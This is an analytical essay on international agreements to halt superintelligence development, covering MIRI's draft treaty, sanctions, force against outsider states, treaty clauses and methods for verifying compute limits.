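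A US–China agreement would do more to keep AI chips out of Russia than any new inspection technology could, because China and Hong Kong supplied 92 percent of Russia's recorded imports of AI-related chips in 2024. If Beijing enforced the ban on selling these chips to Russia, Russian buyers would have to rely on smugglers in countries such as India, and both the United States and China would be trying to stop the smuggling.

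Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so MIRI expects an outsider's stock to shrink over time. Better algorithms can more than make up for this. Suppose an outsider with 10,000 chips loses a fifth of them each year without replacement. After three years it has about 5,100. But if algorithms triple the value of each chip every year, its effective compute grows 2.4 times a year (0.8 × 3) and is almost 14 times larger after three years. Denying the outsider new chips would contain it only if algorithmic progress also slowed to about 1.25 times a year. To slow it that much, the parties would have to stop publishing their methods, and probably stop much of the research as well.

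General economic sanctions need the cooperation of the target's main trading partners, a demand that the target can meet, and a believable promise to lift the sanctions if it complies. Sanctions on Iran came close to meeting these conditions in 2012, when European and American measures cut its oil exports by about half. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, which gave other governments a reason to doubt such promises.

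Researchers disagree about how often sanctions work. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged them at least partly successful in about a third of the cases they studied. Robert Pape, a political scientist, re-examined 40 successes from an earlier edition of that study and accepted only five. North Korea's case suggests that sanctions on AI should begin before a state outside the agreement has a dangerous model.

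### The draft superintelligence agreement

In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published a full treaty text that combines nearly all of these tools. They want to stop the development of superintelligence until scientists know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

| Subject | Rule for parties | Consequence for non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China at first; decisions need both | No vote |
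| Training | Monitored above 10^22 FLOP, banned above 10^24 | A run above the ban counts as an attempt at superintelligence |
| Chip clusters | Above 16 H100-equivalents, only at declared sites under monitoring | No right to own unmonitored clusters |
| New chips | Tracked from the factory to the data centre | Sellers refuse them AI chips and chipmaking machines by default |
| Research | No work that brings superintelligence closer or undermines verification | Parties' citizens may not help them with such work |
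| Leaving | 12 months' notice, during which the state gives up or disables its large clusters | A former party remains subject to enforcement |
| Enforcement | Inspections and a procedure for disputes | Sanctions, then sabotage or force as a last resort |

Parties would have 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared sites. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, would have to approve in writing every training run between the two limits. A technical body would run the system day to day. In an emergency, its director could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council agreed to keep it.

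The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, well below the current frontier. DeepSeek's V3 took about three times that much computation, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Many of those are freely available and nobody can recall them, so Scher and colleagues would also ban further training of older models beyond 10^23 FLOP. The cluster limit supports the training limit, because sixteen H100s would need about two years to complete a 10^24 FLOP run, even on optimistic assumptions. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

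Because many outsiders could break such low limits, Scher and colleagues' agreement needs almost every country to join. Its council could expand to include Russia, but every member has a veto, so Russia could then block decisions as it did in Geneva. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the council 15 seats, including five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Most decisions need only a majority, so Russia would have a vote but no veto. Neither would the United States or China have a veto, which makes it doubtful that either would sign.

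### Force against an outsider

Under the draft, a party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which range from hacking and seizing chips to air strikes on data centres. These must be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, may be used only after milder measures have failed. The attacker has to announce what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow the government. Parties don't have to attack outsiders themselves, but according to MIRI's summary they must not impede reasonable measures. China, for example, would have to promise not to obstruct reasonable American action against a Russian data centre.

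Scher and colleagues cite several precedents. Stuxnet, a computer program that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In 1998 American and British aircraft attacked Iraq after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors.

Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and neither country could respond with a nuclear strike. Iran had no nuclear weapons either. Nobody has bombed North Korea's nuclear sites since its first nuclear test.

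The low training limit makes this problem worse. Russia's Chervonenkis supercomputer could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about two months, so Russia could violate the ban with a machine it already has. The American president would then have to threaten a country with more than 4,000 nuclear warheads over a model trained with less compute than one DeepSeek released openly in 2024. Hardly anyone in Moscow would believe the threat. It might be more believable against a run a hundred times larger, but the president would still have to weigh a possible AI catastrophe against a possible nuclear war.

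Sabotage is more plausible, for the same reasons that hacking is the most likely part of mutual assured AI malfunction, but it is unreliable against an isolated country. Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried to use a version of Stuxnet on North Korea about five years earlier but failed to reach the computers that ran its nuclear programme.

Force also damages hardware much more than knowledge. After the strikes of June 2025, international inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium. Bombing a data centre could likewise stop a training run, but a model that had already been trained could survive as a copy on a portable drive.

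### Legality and the Security Council

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or they are acting in self-defence, which Article 51 allows "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51, arguing that superintelligence could arrive so fast and do so much harm that self-defence has to begin before it arrives.

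This is a weak reading of present law. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is not an attack, and its owner may not intend one. Israel said it had bombed the Iraqi reactor in self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the Charter.

Writing the right into a treaty would not solve the problem. Parties can promise not to treat Protective Actions as aggression, but under the law of treaties they can't bind a state that has not consented. The UN Charter also overrides other treaties where they conflict with it. Scher and colleagues would have their council review each action afterwards, but the council decides by consensus, so it could not condemn a US strike unless the United States agreed.

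Security Council authorisation would make force legal. The draft lists an appeal to the Council among the milder steps, and Trager and colleagues warn that such referrals are highly politicised. Russia could veto any action against itself and would probably protect a partner too. In 2017 it vetoed the renewal of the Council's investigation of chemical attacks in Syria, and in 2024 its veto ended the UN's monitoring of the North Korea sanctions.

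The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the veto. If a participant complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Vetoing that vote would therefore let the sanctions return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia could not block them, but it and China refused to recognise them. Russia had also voted for the procedure when it was aimed at Iran, and would have little reason to accept one aimed at itself.

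Governments can use the milder tools under their own laws, without Security Council approval. They can refuse to sell chips, block uncertified AI services and offer computing time. Russia's veto therefore matters mostly for the use of force and for sanctions that bind every UN member.

### Clauses that let parties respond

If the parties can't stop an outsider, they can reserve the right to respond to what it does. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan. France and Italy refused these limits, and Britain worried about what they might build. An "escalator clause" therefore let a party exceed its limits if a non-party's new ships threatened its security. The party had to tell the other two how much it wanted to build and why, and they could then make proportionate increases. In 1936 Britain used the clause to keep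 40,000 tons of old destroyers.

Japan walked out of the talks on the next treaty, which Britain, the United States and France signed in London in March 1936. The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and also had an escalator clause. In February 1938 the three countries asked Japan whether it was building anything larger, and Japan refused to answer. They invoked the clause and raised the limit to 45,000 tons that June. Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937.

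The clause let the parties respond together while keeping their other limits and their exchange of information. But they had to guess what Japan was doing, and they underestimated it.

An AI agreement could have a similar clause that raises the limit from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP if a non-party completes a run above 10^25. That makes sense if the parties mainly fear falling behind, but if they fear losing control of AI, a higher limit would add their own dangerous models to the outsider's. The MIRI draft instead gives the director an emergency power to tighten the limits when new methods make smaller runs dangerous.

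A blunter response is to give parties a right to withdraw. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered defence against missiles from "rogue" states, none of which had been a party. Finke would include a withdrawal clause in an AI agreement only because a non-party might catch up. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave the clause out, because such clauses caused so much trouble in the missile treaty and with North Korea.

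Finke's four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If an outsider that already has the chips for a training run at the limit builds a data centre that quickly, it can start training after four months and finish a three-month run after seven. A party that gives notice on the day construction starts can begin a larger run just as the outsider begins training. With the 12 months' notice in the MIRI draft, the party would remain bound for five months after the outsider had finished. Each month that the construction goes unnoticed puts the party another month behind.

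Four months' notice is short for a treaty. Finke notes that about 72 percent of 86 international agreements in one survey require more. But four months might be too long if the limit is low, because small data centres take less time to build than the fastest planned gigawatt centre, which will take 12 months. Finke would also end the agreement after five years unless the parties extended it or agreed on conditions for relaxing the limit, so they would have to reconsider their position towards outsiders anyway.

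The two proposals differ because Finke assumes that the parties can't reliably stop an outsider and need to stay ahead of it, while Scher and colleagues assume that the parties can stop it. Scher and colleagues also fear that an easy exit would restart the race. Finke's assumption seems safer when the outsider has nuclear weapons, and Scher's when it is a small state that imports all its chips.

### Accommodation and the Indian precedent

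Parties can also make a deal with a state that will never sign. India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have required it to give up its nuclear weapons. For years, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, would not sell reactors or fuel to countries like India that had nuclear facilities outside international inspection. The group exempted India on 6 September 2008, after the United States put heavy pressure on doubters such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand. In return, India opened 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors, promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and tightened its export controls.

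The exemption brought inspectors into sites they had not visited before, and India has not tested a bomb since. But India could now import uranium for its civilian reactors and save its own for weapons. Its arsenal has grown from perhaps 60 or 70 warheads in 2008 to about 180. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. From 2009 it blocked the start of talks on a treaty to end the production of bomb material, partly because of the Indian deal.

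Under the Montreal Protocol, parties may treat an outside state as one of them if it can show that it follows the rules. An AI agreement could offer similar terms by allowing parties to sell chips to a non-party that lets inspectors into its large clusters. This would suit India, which objects in principle to limits on its own models, and Taiwan, which China would not accept as a party.

The parties should not copy India's exemption for military sites, though. Eight of India's power reactors stayed closed to inspectors, which was tolerable because India already had the bomb. With AI, one uninspected military cluster could be used to train a model that the agreement forbids. Other states outside the agreement would also learn that they could get chips without signing, so the terms would have to be the same for all of them.

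### Cheating by the parties

Dodge and Hochberg think the main danger is that China would sign an agreement and cheat, not that other states would stay out. They argue that American courts and agencies would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. A pause would also give China, which is behind, time to catch up. They consider verification against an adversary nearly impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector could not tell from an inventory how it was being used.

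They are right about how models are used, but a limit on training depends on chips, which inspectors can count. How hard the limit is to check depends heavily on where it is set. Scher and colleagues give rough guesses of how easily intelligence services and police could find clusters of different sizes.

| H100s in a secret cluster | How hard it is to find | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
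|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 290 days | 79 years |

A cheater needs only about 80 chips to break a limit of 10^24 FLOP within a year, whereas breaking a limit of 10^26 in that time requires a cluster that spies would probably find. Dodge and Hochberg's objection is therefore much stronger against the MIRI draft than against a higher limit. A cheater could also spread a training run over many small sites, which makes every row of the table less reassuring.

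Inspectors also have to know what the declared chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which the owner declares every job its chips have run. Inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs on a computer that both sides trust and check that the results match. They then work out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run. In 90 days, 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours, and a 10^24 FLOP run takes about 700,000. Inspectors would have to account for about 97 percent of the chip-hours to rule out a run of that size. They could rule out a 10^26 FLOP run without checking any jobs, because it would take more than three times the chip-hours available.

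Limiting the connections between groups of chips is another promising method. When a model answers questions, little data leaves the group. For example, 128 chips that each write 1,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, produce half a megabyte a second in total. But chips that train a model together have to exchange updates to its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days over a link limited to one megabyte a second. A training run with 50,000 exchanges would last over 300 years. Newer methods let groups of chips exchange updates far less often, and 100 exchanges would take under eight months, so inspectors would need to combine this limit with other checks.

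Chips that leave a declared site could end up in a state outside the agreement. To detect this, inspectors can count chips and install cameras, much as nuclear inspectors do. Future chips could also report their approximate location by replying to a server. A signal travels about 200 kilometres a millisecond through optical fibre, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request must be less than about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip sold in Mumbai and smuggled to Moscow could not reply to a server in Mumbai in time. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to identify itself, and current chips are not secure enough to prevent that.

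Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of their verification methods needed years of research. A year later, Scher and colleagues still expected secure monitoring devices on chips to take another two to five years and knew of no significant recent progress. Both works propose letting inspectors into the data centres instead. Inspections are a good answer to the claim that verification is technically impossible, but they require China and the United States to accept foreign inspectors in some of their most sensitive buildings.

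Under the MIRI draft, a party that suspects another of hiding a cluster can ask for an inspection within 24 hours, but the council has to approve the request by consensus. China or the United States could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory. Both countries could still rely on their own spies, and whistleblowers could get asylum abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours, but no party has ever requested one.
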